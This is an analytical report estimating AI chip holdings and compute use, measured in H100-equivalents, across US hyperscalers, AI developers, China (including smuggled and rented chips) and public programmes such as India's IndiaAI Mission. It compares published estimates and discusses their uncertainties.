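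Epoch AI checks the shares against the companies' published capital spending. The check works best for Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have taken a falling part of its capital spending in a year when it was rapidly building AI data centres. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised the share to 13%. However, when it estimated the shares from capital spending, it got about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. Capital spending can therefore rule out a share that is far off, but it can't settle a difference of two or three percentage points. One percentage point of Nvidia's sales to the end of 2025 equals about 130,000 H100e.

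The estimate of Oracle's share relies even more on capital spending, because few analysts cover its chip purchases. Oracle spent about half as much as Meta in 2025, but a larger share of its spending went to equipment because it leases its buildings. The adopted share implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. By September, about 250,000 H100e were running at its largest site, a campus in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI. That is about half of the estimated purchases, which is plausible for one very large project.

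The researchers then adjusted the shares until they agreed with Nvidia's statements. For the quarter to January 2026, they scaled all five companies' shares down to a combined 53%. This agreement is therefore not evidence that the split between companies is right.

### Owners whose chips are easier to trace

For xAI, Epoch AI adds up the capacity of the two Colossus data centres instead of using sales figures. It also has better evidence for CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave's filings show that it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts in 2024, or 1,472 watts per chip including the rest of the server. In 2025 it disclosed only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave owned about 520,000 chips at the end of that year, allowing for the higher power needs of newer chips and including chips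 awaiting installation. Renting out the installed chips at market prices would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

All TPUs up to the end of 2025 count as Google's and all Trainium chips as Amazon's, because there is no sign that either company had delivered any to outside buyers. AMD's chips go mostly to Meta and Microsoft. Omdia estimated that Meta bought about 50% of AMD's main AI chip in 2024 and Microsoft about 30%. Epoch AI considers both estimates high and puts Meta's share at 30–60% for 2025.

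The researchers combine these uncertainties using Monte Carlo simulation. They give each uncertain input a range, and a program picks a random value from each range, calculates the size of the fleet, and repeats this thousands of times. The published estimate is the median result, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

### Holdings at the end of 2025

| Owner | Median, end of 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval (million H100e) | Chips |
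|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 | 4.25–5.85 | TPU 3.73, Nvidia 1.23 |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | – | Mostly Nvidia, some AMD |
| Amazon | about 2.5 | – | Nvidia and Trainium |
| Meta | 2.31 | 1.87–2.84 | Nvidia 1.84, AMD 0.46 |
| Oracle | just over 1 | – | Mostly Nvidia |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 0.81–0.87 | Nvidia |
| xAI | 0.55 | 0.55–0.71 | Nvidia |

A dash marks a rounded median quoted without an interval. The xAI row covers the chips in operation at Colossus 1 and 2.

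Google's fleet was about a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs made up three-quarters of that fleet, and Google was well behind Microsoft and Meta in Nvidia chips. The five hyperscalers in the table held about 14.3 million H100e in total. This is consistent with Epoch AI's separate figure of 71% for their share of the world's AI compute, since 71% of the world total of 20 million H100e is 14.2 million. Their share was 63% at the start of 2024.

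CoreWeave and xAI together held another 7%, and Chinese companies held just over 5%. The remaining share, about 17% or 3.4 million H100e, belonged to owners that nobody has fully listed. Together, these owners had more computing power than Amazon. Many are smaller neoclouds. Tesla is one of the few to have disclosed a figure, reporting 120,000 H100e of training capacity in September 2025.

Two companies' intervals can overlap even when there is little doubt about which owns more. If Nvidia sold more chips than estimated, for example, all of its customers would own more, and their order would stay the same. The order of Amazon and Meta is less certain than Google's lead because the gap between them is small and each has many chips from a maker other than Nvidia.

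These figures count chips sold, many of which were not yet running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that a chip takes between half a quarter and two quarters to go from sale to operation. Google's and Meta's fleets were growing quickly, so chips not yet in operation made up a large part of them. Counting only operating chips reduces Google's total to 3.42 million H100e (interval 2.62 to 4.55 million) and Meta's to 1.72 million (interval 1.31 to 2.29 million).

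### What the AI developers had to work with

In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the estimates of compute use for December 2025 are as follows.

| Developer | Median (million H100e) | 90% interval (million H100e) | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own figures for electric power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | A share of Google's fleet |
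| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A competitor's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | A share of Meta's fleet, plus rented chips |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Capacity of its data centres |

OpenAI said it was using 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, and a Blackwell chip needs about 2,090. OpenAI's capacity would have supported 1.3 million H100e if every chip had been an H100, or 2.3 million if every chip had been a Blackwell. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, so its estimate falls between the two.

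OpenAI's statement does not make clear whether 1.9 gigawatts covers only the computing equipment or whole buildings, including cooling. Epoch AI estimates a 90% chance that it covers only the equipment. If it instead covers whole buildings, the true figure is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. A second method, based on spending, supports the equipment-only reading. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at market rental prices suggests about 1.64 million H100e by the end of the year. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000 H100e.

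Epoch AI bases its estimate for Anthropic on a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Because OpenAI had an interest in how the comparison looked, Epoch AI uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. About half of the power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide fewer H100e per megawatt than the Nvidia chips and TPUs that made up the rest. The whole fleet averages 865 H100e per megawatt, which gives 1.19 million H100e for 1,377 megawatts.

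Reported spending suggests that Anthropic has less compute than this estimate. It spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI. If it also had 42% of OpenAI's compute, it would have about 730,000 H100e, below the bottom of its interval. But yearly spending would understate its compute in December if most of the growth came late in the year, and Trainium chips and TPUs may also have cost it less than Nvidia's.

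Amazon's data centres are better evidence of how much compute Anthropic used. At the end of 2025, the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), and a Mississippi site that Anthropic probably also used held about 200,000. Anthropic rented Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere too, so a total of only 730,000 H100e seems unlikely.

**Google DeepMind.** For DeepMind, the problem is how Google divides its fleet. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI compute went to its cloud business in 2025. DeepMind's models use part of that half, because the cloud business also sells access to Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. DeepMind shares the other half with search, advertising and many other services. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's work took about 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest:

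- 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46% of Google's operating fleet
- 46% × 3.42 million = about 1.58 million H100e

Neither percentage comes from Google. The first is fairly low because Google probably trailed Anthropic and OpenAI in sales of AI to businesses, and Anthropic used less than a million H100e for inference. The second is based on a line in Alphabet's accounts that consists mostly of shared AI research. That line was $16.8 billion in 2025, close to OpenAI's $19 billion for research and development, which suggests a research effort of similar size.

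SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's compute. This is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement, because if half of the compute served the cloud business and 40% went to training, only 10% would remain for Gemini's consumer users, search and advertising. Epoch AI considers an overall DeepMind share of anywhere from a third to two-thirds plausible.

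**Meta Superintelligence Labs.** Meta's AI laboratory competes for chips with the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. These systems are also large neural networks, and they support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year. Early in 2025, Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its "core business", which includes these systems. That does not show how Meta divided its AI chips, because the core business also needs things other than AI. For example, if 70% of the spending went to AI and 51% of the total went to the core business, these systems could have received as little as 30% of the AI spending.

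Outside estimates put the laboratory's share at around half. Some come from offhand remarks on a podcast, and Epoch AI calls its own range, 33–80%, "pretty rough". Applying the middle of the range to Meta's operating fleet gives about 890,000 H100e, and chips Meta had begun to rent from cloud companies may add another 90,000.

**SpaceXAI.** The two Colossus sites had about 554,000 H100e in operation, based partly on company statements. Smaller sites and rented chips bring the total to about 615,000. Epoch AI's documentation gives a median of 635,000 and an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. Epoch AI puts the chance that part of Colossus 2's next phase was already running at one in three.

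OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is too small to be certain, and SpaceXAI was probably fifth. The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic is slightly uneven because cloud companies run both developers' models for their own customers. Anthropic pays for that computing, so its estimate includes it. OpenAI did not pay for the chips Microsoft used this way, so its estimate probably excludes them. Counting them could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%, to about 2.2 million H100e.

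The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the world's operating AI compute if 16 million H100e were running, or 51% if 12 million were. Cloud customers, smaller developers and other kinds of AI used the rest. Epoch AI has no estimate for the in-house laboratories at Microsoft and Amazon, but thinks they might also have a lot of compute.

Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together owned about 7 million H100e, but none of the five developers is part of these companies. OpenAI and Anthropic together used almost 3 million H100e but owned very few. A rule that applied to owners would therefore mainly affect different companies from a rule that applied to developers.

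### Changes since December 2025

Epoch AI first released its estimates of compute use in September 2026, but they only run through December 2025. Evidence on individual companies suggests that both tables are out of date.

By mid-2026, Colossus 1 and 2 had grown to about 1.4 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. SpaceXAI kept about 1.1 million of that after its parent, SpaceX, rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Anthropic gained about 280,000 H100e from that deal and another 200,000 from new chips at the Indiana campus. These two additions alone equal 40% of the December estimate of its compute. Google, the largest owner, agreed to rent 110,000 chips, probably equivalent to about 280,000 H100e, from SpaceX starting in October 2026.

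Anthropic is also becoming an owner. It has ordered $21 billion of TPUs directly from Broadcom, which is aiming to supply 1 gigawatt in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this is about 600,000 TPUv7s, or about 1.4 million H100e. If Broadcom delivers them, Anthropic will own more computing power than Oracle did at the end of 2025, and Google will no longer be the only owner of TPUs. Google received roughly 2 million TPUs in 2025, and some analysts forecast total shipments of more than 4 million in 2026.

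### How wrong could the estimates be?

The analysts estimated each company's share in 2024 and the first weeks of 2025. Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, so each company bought a large part of its fleet after those estimates. Epoch AI had to extend the shares using capital spending and Nvidia's statements about the whole group. For AMD's chips, it relies on a single firm's estimate for 2024, which affects Meta most because AMD's chips make up a fifth of Meta's fleet.

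Past corrections show how large the errors can be. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the sales data records that Epoch cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after an announcement by Amazon, a reduction of roughly 700,000 H100e. Two months earlier, Epoch had raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36% after specialists advised it on the mix of TPU versions and on Broadcom's margins. The current interval for those TPUs extends only about 20% either side of the median, so another correction of that size would move the estimate outside it. In April 2026, the *Changelog* (2026) for the owners data reported that an accounting error had counted about 1 million H100e of Oracle's chips twice, which inflated the world total by about 5% but did not change Oracle's own figure.

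The intervals cover uncertainty about the inputs that the researchers thought to vary. They are less likely to capture mistaken assumptions or accounting errors, such as those that led to corrections in the TPU and Oracle figures.

Chips that have worn out or been scrapped matter less. The holdings are running totals of sales since 2022, and Epoch AI assumes that a chip lasts three to six years, so some of the oldest may be gone. Nvidia's revenue from AI hardware in the year to January 2023 was $11.3 billion, enough to buy 750,000 to 1.1 million A100s, the H100's predecessor, at $10,000 to $15,000 each. An A100 counts as about 0.32 H100e, so even if owners had scrapped all of these chips, the Nvidia total would fall by only 240,000 to 360,000 H100e, or less than 3%.

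A larger uncertainty is how much work the chips do. The estimates of compute use include every chip available to a developer, even if it is sometimes idle. At 30% utilisation, OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e would do as much work as 1.04 million at 50%.

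## How much AI compute does China have?

Chinese companies owned about 1.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. This was just over 5% of the world's AI compute and less than half of what Meta owned. A count published a few months later put the compute available to China at 2.8 million H100e, and by late 2026 published totals had reached 4.6 million.

The first two figures differ mostly because they cover different chips. Chinese AI developers use foreign chips bought legally, chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers, Nvidia chips smuggled past US export controls, and chips rented in data centres abroad. Epoch AI's 5% includes legal imports and Huawei's chips, but not smuggled or rented ones.

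Whether China exceeds a compute cap can depend on which chips are counted. *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, an article in the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that in December 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, proposed export rules that would hold China's total AI compute to 10% of America's. The five US hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI held about 15.7 million H100e at that time, which would put the cap at about 1.6 million. China was below this level if only its legal imports and Huawei chips are counted, but well above it if smuggled and rented chips are included.

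### Legal imports and Chinese-made chips

Epoch AI's median estimate of China's stock of legally acquired Nvidia chips is about 400,000 H100e. This includes the A800, H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with successive US export rules, and 10–20% of the A100s that Nvidia sold before the first controls in 2022. Nvidia doesn't appear to have published sales of the A800 or H800, so Epoch AI inferred them from Chinese purchases while they were on sale.

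Epoch AI also assigns all of Huawei's Ascend chips to China, because it found no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that China has about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 700,000 H100e in total. Adding the Nvidia chips and about 22,000 H100e from AMD brings China's total to 1.12 million H100e, or 5.6% of the world total of 20 million. Epoch AI published its estimate of "just over 5%" nine days before it removed the double-counted Oracle chips from the world total, but that correction raises China's share by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

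H20s make up more than half of China's stock of Nvidia chips. China bought about 1.5 million of them, but each has only 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, so together they equal 224,000 H100e. The H20 also has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for inference. Measuring in H100e therefore understates China's capacity to serve users.

Epoch AI's figure omits China's smaller chipmakers. ChinaTalk's April count includes nine of them, led by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head with 470,000 chips. Most of their chips are slow, and the nine together add only about 204,000 H100e. Including Huawei, Chinese-made chips total 904,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Legal imports add 460,000 H100e (395,000 to 570,000).

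Legal imports have changed since then. The US has approved sales of Nvidia's H200, but Beijing has in effect blocked them to encourage use of Chinese chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Chinese companies have instead bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. These cards are mostly useful for simpler work, and neither Epoch AI's estimate nor ChinaTalk's April count includes them.

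### Smuggled chips

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the first detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. They estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in during 2024, with a 90% interval of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. Part of their evidence was a set of 132 listings for export-controlled chips on Chinese online marketplaces (CNAS 2025). The stocks stated in these listings implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

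ChinaTalk's April estimate treats the 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e and adds 312,000 for 2025, for a total of 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million). ChinaTalk had raised the 2025 figure by 30%, from 240,000, because US prosecutors accused several people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting Nvidia servers to China.

The highest of the three estimates, 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025 (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million), comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggled compute in two ways, from chips leaving the legal supply chain and from chips sold to buyers in China.

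On the export side, indictments and press investigations allege that about 282,000 H100e were diverted or went missing. The Supermicro case and one involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for almost nine-tenths of this. Epoch AI reduces the total to allow for allegations that may be false, then scales it up for undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10% and 80% of diversion has come to light, with a median of 25%. The resulting estimate is 530,000 H100e.

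To estimate from the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each moving about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This method gives 700,000 H100e for the two years. The two results are close, but their intervals are so wide that they would probably have overlapped anyway.

The detection rate for chip smuggling matters most, and Epoch AI has little direct evidence for it. Epoch AI based the rate partly on other crimes: about 25% of tax evasion cases and 33% of corporate fraud cases are detected. Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than tax evasion.

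Trade statistics provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on chips at the same price per H100e as in the Supermicro case, it would have covered about 180,000 H100e. Some of these chips may also appear in the indictments.

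Including Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips, the chips inside China come to about 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the world total. At the top of Epoch's interval for smuggling, the total would be 2.7 million, a little over half of Google's fleet.

### Chips rented abroad

When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, they already count as the holdings of their owner, such as Oracle. US export controls generally allowed such rentals until November 2026.

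Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Chinese companies probably also rent chips in the US, but less is known about this. Carnegie suggests they prefer other countries because the US government has more power to gather intelligence inside the US.

ChinaTalk's April estimate of the compute Chinese companies rent is 1.03 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk counted known projects by ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, added ranges for data centres elsewhere, and multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered deals. It asked the four major US cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say.

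The same article claims that long-distance delays probably make the rented chips unusable for large-scale training. A reader objected, with good reason, that during training the chips in a data centre have to exchange data with each other very quickly but hardly need to communicate with engineers in China. Carnegie's account of Alibaba and ByteDance also contradicts the claim, and ChinaTalk later modelled rented clusters as suitable for training.

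### A check based on workloads

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April ChinaTalk article, estimated China's AI compute at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million, by adding up legal imports, Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips and rented chips. A second ChinaTalk article with the same title, published the next day, reached the same total by estimating how much computing China's AI services and developers need. The authors did not share their results with each other until both estimates were finished.

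The second estimate starts with chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses of finished models:

- 237,000 H100e busy with inference at an average moment ÷ 55% utilisation = 431,000
- 431,000 + 128,000 for training = about 560,000
- 560,000 ÷ 20% = 2.8 million

The last step allows for chips in transit, in reserve or idle between training runs. The 20% figure is a judgement based on conversations and common estimates. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

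The calculation also counts some idle time twice. The article defines the 20% as the share of all China's chips that are working at a given moment, but the 560,000 already includes idle chips. The training estimate of 298 million H100e-hours a year equals about 34,000 H100e running all year. Adding that to the 237,000 and dividing by 20% gives only about 1.4 million. The agreement between the two articles is therefore weak support for 2.8 million.

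### ChinaTalk's model of November 2026

In November 2026, after the US restricted this kind of renting, ChinaTalk published a new model that estimates China's total compute supply, including chips rented abroad. It also estimates how much of that supply is usable for frontier training, measured as chips installed in clusters of more than 2,000. Chips rented abroad provide about a fifth of the total supply and a third of the frontier-usable part. Their share of the frontier-usable part is higher because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips.

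ChinaTalk's figure of roughly 1.2 million H100s, given alongside the one-third share, probably covers only China's rented chips, though the wording could also mean all frontier-usable compute. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Southeast Asia, which ChinaTalk says would have added about as much compute as China's "entire rented pool". An H200 counts as one H100e, so that pool must be about 1.1 or 1.2 million H100e. If 1.2 million were the total frontier-usable compute, the rented third would be only 400,000, yet sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, with probable Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100e between January and October alone.

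On this reading, China had about 6 million H100e of compute in total, of which about 3.6 million was frontier-usable. ChinaTalk describes its numbers as illustrative. The rented pool is about as large as Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, but several Chinese developers share it.

In April, ChinaTalk estimated that more than a third of China's compute was rented. The estimated share has since fallen, mainly because the estimate for compute that isn't rented rose from about 1.8 million H100e to about 4.8 million, while the estimate for rented compute rose only slightly. New chips are unlikely to explain the whole increase. Tom's Hardware puts China's domestic AI chip supply for all of 2026 at up to 3.5 million chips, which would be 2.8 million H100e even if every chip were as fast as an Ascend 910C. Much of the change probably comes from different assumptions in the new model.

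The April figure for rented chips also looks high compared with the new model. If the pool was 1.2 million H100e in November and had grown by 700,000 since January, it started the year at about 500,000, half the April estimate. The allowance for undiscovered deals may explain some of the difference.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates a similar amount of rented compute but a lower total. It puts China's compute at 4.6 million H100e in 2026, including 1 million from remote access, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the study. According to the Hindustan Times, IFP attributes about a fifth of the supply to smuggling, which would be roughly 900,000 H100e. Before the new US rule, IFP expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027 and the rented part to reach 2.8 million.

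ChinaTalk modeled the rule's effect and estimates that each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute it stops would put China's frontier compute a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. Oracle cancelled a lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent shortly before the rule appeared, so the rented pool could shrink quickly.

### Why Huawei's rated speed may overstate its compute

Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as China's main source of new AI compute, but only when chips are counted by rated speed. By that measure, an Ascend 910C equals almost 0.8 H100e, about five times as much as an Nvidia H20. Yet ChinaTalk's *Not All Compute* article says the 910C performs slightly worse than an H20 in training. If the two chips performed equally in training, China's 650,000 910Cs would provide about 97,000 H100e for that purpose instead of about 500,000, and the total compute of its Chinese-made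 chips would fall by almost half.

That is probably close to the worst case, since it rests on one brief comparison. Chips usually lose some performance to memory, networking and software, and a long training run also needs thousands of them to work together without frequent failures. According to ChinaTalk's April count, independent testers had not yet assessed Huawei's hardware on ClusterMAX, a rating system for AI clusters.

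Better evidence may come soon. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Success would show that the chips can handle a large frontier run, though not how efficiently. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese systems can sustain such runs.

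Huawei's output is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware gives 1.6 million chips for 2026, which would be almost 1.3 million H100e at the 910C's rating. In June 2026 testimony, David Feith cites an IFP estimate equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s, or 155,000 to 400,000 H100e at about 2.5 H100e each. Both figures could be right only if the average Huawei chip were worth a quarter of an H100 or less.

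### What Chinese official totals measure

In April 2026, China's industry ministry put the country's AI computing capacity at 1,882 exaflops, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Dark Pool*. A government speech cited by a reader of ChinaTalk's April count gave 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025. The ministry's figure equals 1.9 million H100e if it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, or 950,000 if it refers to 8-bit.

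The 16-bit conversion is close to ChinaTalk's April count of 1.8 million H100e inside China. This is mildly reassuring, but the two totals may not include the same chips. The official total could include older and slower processors that ChinaTalk left out. It might also include smuggled chips, since selling them within China isn't illegal.

China AI Dispatch compares the ministry's figure with the Top500 list of supercomputers, which it puts at roughly 300 exaflops, and warns that the methods differ. The comparison has little value because the Top500 ranks machines by their performance in 64-bit arithmetic and lists only some of the world's systems.

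An official total like this adds up the rated speeds of computing hardware in China. It leaves out compute rented abroad, and it doesn't show how much of the capacity is idle, how fast it runs in practice, or how many chips are in clusters large enough for frontier training. AI developers can also run short of compute despite a large national total. In the month the ministry published its figure, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu had outages and rationed their services for lack of computing power, according to Caixin Global's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026).

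### The estimates side by side

Comparisons with the US also depend on which compute is counted. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projects that compute installed in the US in 2027 will be six or seven times the total available to Chinese companies, or 12 times if the US strictly enforces controls on smuggling, renting and H200 sales. IFP estimates that the US currently has about 16 times as much training compute as China.

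In the table, "all sources" means legal imports, Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips and rented chips. A dash means that no range is given.

| Source | Date | What it counts | Estimate (million H100e) | Range (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, converted by Epoch AI | During 2024 | Smuggled chips | 0.10 | 0.01–0.60 |
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | Legal imports and Huawei chips | about 1.1 | – |
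| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | Smuggled chips | 0.66 | 0.29–1.6 |
| Chinese government speech | End of 2025 | Official national capacity | 0.8 (8-bit) or 1.6 (16-bit) | – |
| Chinese industry ministry | April 2026 | Official national capacity | 0.95 (8-bit) or 1.9 (16-bit) | – |
| ChinaTalk, chip count | April 2026 | Smuggled chips, to end of 2025 | 0.45 | 0.19–1.3 |
| ChinaTalk, chip count | April 2026 | Rented chips | 1.03 | 0.6–1.8 |
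| ChinaTalk, chip count | April 2026 | All sources | 2.8 | 1.8–4.8 |
| ChinaTalk, workloads | April 2026 | Chips needed for China's AI use | 2.8 | 1.9–5.6 |
| IFP, reported by ServerNews | 2026 | Rented chips | 1.0 | – |
| IFP, reported by ServerNews | 2026 | All sources | 4.6 | – |
| ChinaTalk, new model | November 2026 | Rented chips | about 1.2 | – |
| ChinaTalk, new model | November 2026 | Frontier-usable compute | about 3.6 (implied) | – |
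| ChinaTalk, new model | November 2026 | All sources | about 6 (implied) | – |

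## How much do national clouds and public programmes hold?

Eight large public or state-backed AI computing programmes outside China have together installed roughly 250,000 H100e, less than half of what xAI was running at its two Memphis sites at the end of 2025. Their plans total about 5 million H100e, roughly what Google owned at that time.

The figures for India and the UK run into the second half of 2026. Those for the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Japan and the US Department of Energy are mostly what governments, operators and chipmakers had published by late 2025. We therefore count their systems due to open in 2026 as planned, although some may now be running.

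### Turning an announcement into H100e

A government may announce its computing capacity as a number of chips, a speed, an amount of electricity or a multiple of what it already has. A number of chips is the easiest to convert to a common unit, provided the chip models are known. Public programmes use a wider mix of chips than the large companies do, including some designed for scientific simulation.

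| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | about 5,000 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 5,000 | 2.5 |
| AMD MI300X and MI325X | about 2,600 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia GH200 | 1,978 | 1 |
| AMD MI300A | about 1,960 | 1 |
| Intel Max 1550 | about 1,680 | 0.85 |
| Nvidia L40S | 733 | 0.37 |
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 0.32 |
| AMD MI250X | 383 | 0.19 |
| Nvidia L4 | 242 | 0.12 |

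A speed in exaflops (10^18 operations per second) is harder to interpret, because announcements often don't say how many bits each number uses. Computer Weekly's *UK Atomic Energy Authority readies fusion simulation AI supercomputer* puts a British machine called Sunrise at 6.76 exaflops. The machine's power supply suggests that this is a 4-bit speed. Sunrise has 1.4 megawatts, enough for about 670 chips at a Blackwell chip's 2,090 watts, so each chip would have to reach 10 petaflops (10^16 operations per second). That is the 4-bit speed of AMD's MI355X. Computer Weekly names AMD as the maker but gives no model. If the chips are MI355Xs, Sunrise comes to about 1,700 H100e, a quarter of the roughly 6,800 it would come to if 6.76 exaflops were a 16-bit speed.

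The same problem affects larger announcements. Nvidia advertised 2,200 exaflops for two planned US government machines with 110,000 Blackwell chips, or 20 petaflops per chip. That figure is the chip's 4-bit speed, doubled for sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Dividing 2,200 exaflops by the H100's 16-bit speed would give 2.2 million H100e, but converting from the number of chips gives only about 250,000.

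Capacity announced in megawatts can be converted to chips in the same way as OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts. At 2,090 watts per chip, 100 megawatts would run about 48,000 Blackwell chips, or about 110,000 to 120,000 H100e. If the power also has to cover cooling and the rest of the building, these numbers could be up to 40% lower.

### India

The IndiaAI Mission, which the Indian cabinet approved in March 2024, offers start-ups, researchers and public bodies cheap time on AI chips. The government invites cloud companies to supply most of these chips at a fixed hourly price and puts the successful bidders on an approved list. The Indian Express' *India's GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end* reports that private companies pay for the hardware and the state subsidises its users.

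In the first round of bidding for India's programme, companies offered 18,693 GPUs, of which 14,461 were already in their data centres, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025). Including these chips in the programme made them cheaper for its users but did not increase the number of chips in India.

Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that the GPUs offered in the first round included 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s. The ministry classed 15,120 of the offered GPUs as high-end, so 744 high-end chips were of other types. The conversion below assumes that these 744 were AMD's MI300X or MI325X, and that the chips not classed as high-end ranged in speed from the L4 to the L40S.

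| Chips in the first round | Number | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 12,896 | 1 | 12,896 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,480 | 1 | 1,480 |
| Other high-end chips | 744 | 1.3 | about 970 |
| Lower-end chips | 3,573 | 0.12–0.37 | about 430–1,320 |
| Total | 18,693 | 0.84–0.89 (average) | about 15,800–16,700 |

The complete list from one supplier, E2E Networks, gives a similar average. The company offered 700 H100s, 256 H200s and 100 each of the A100, L40S and L4, according to Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*. Those 1,256 chips come to 1,037 H100e, or 0.83 per chip.

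A second round added 15,916 GPUs, and the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) announced a combined 34,333. The headline implied that this capacity already existed, but Inc42 counted only a little over 17,000 installed chips. One supplier, Cyfuture, had 80 of its 1,184 chips in service. In the second round, the cloud company Yotta was to supply 8,192 B200s, which alone equal about 19,000 H100e, more than the entire first round.

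The official count has since risen to 38,231 GPUs in March 2026 (IANS, *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38000 GPUs, 190 projects approved*, 2026) and to more than 45,000 by June (Financial Express, *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*). If the chips from later rounds average one H100e each, 45,000 GPUs are about 46,000 to 56,000 H100e. The number of working chips could be lower, since the government counts "onboarded" chips and the 2025 figures show that some of those had not yet arrived.

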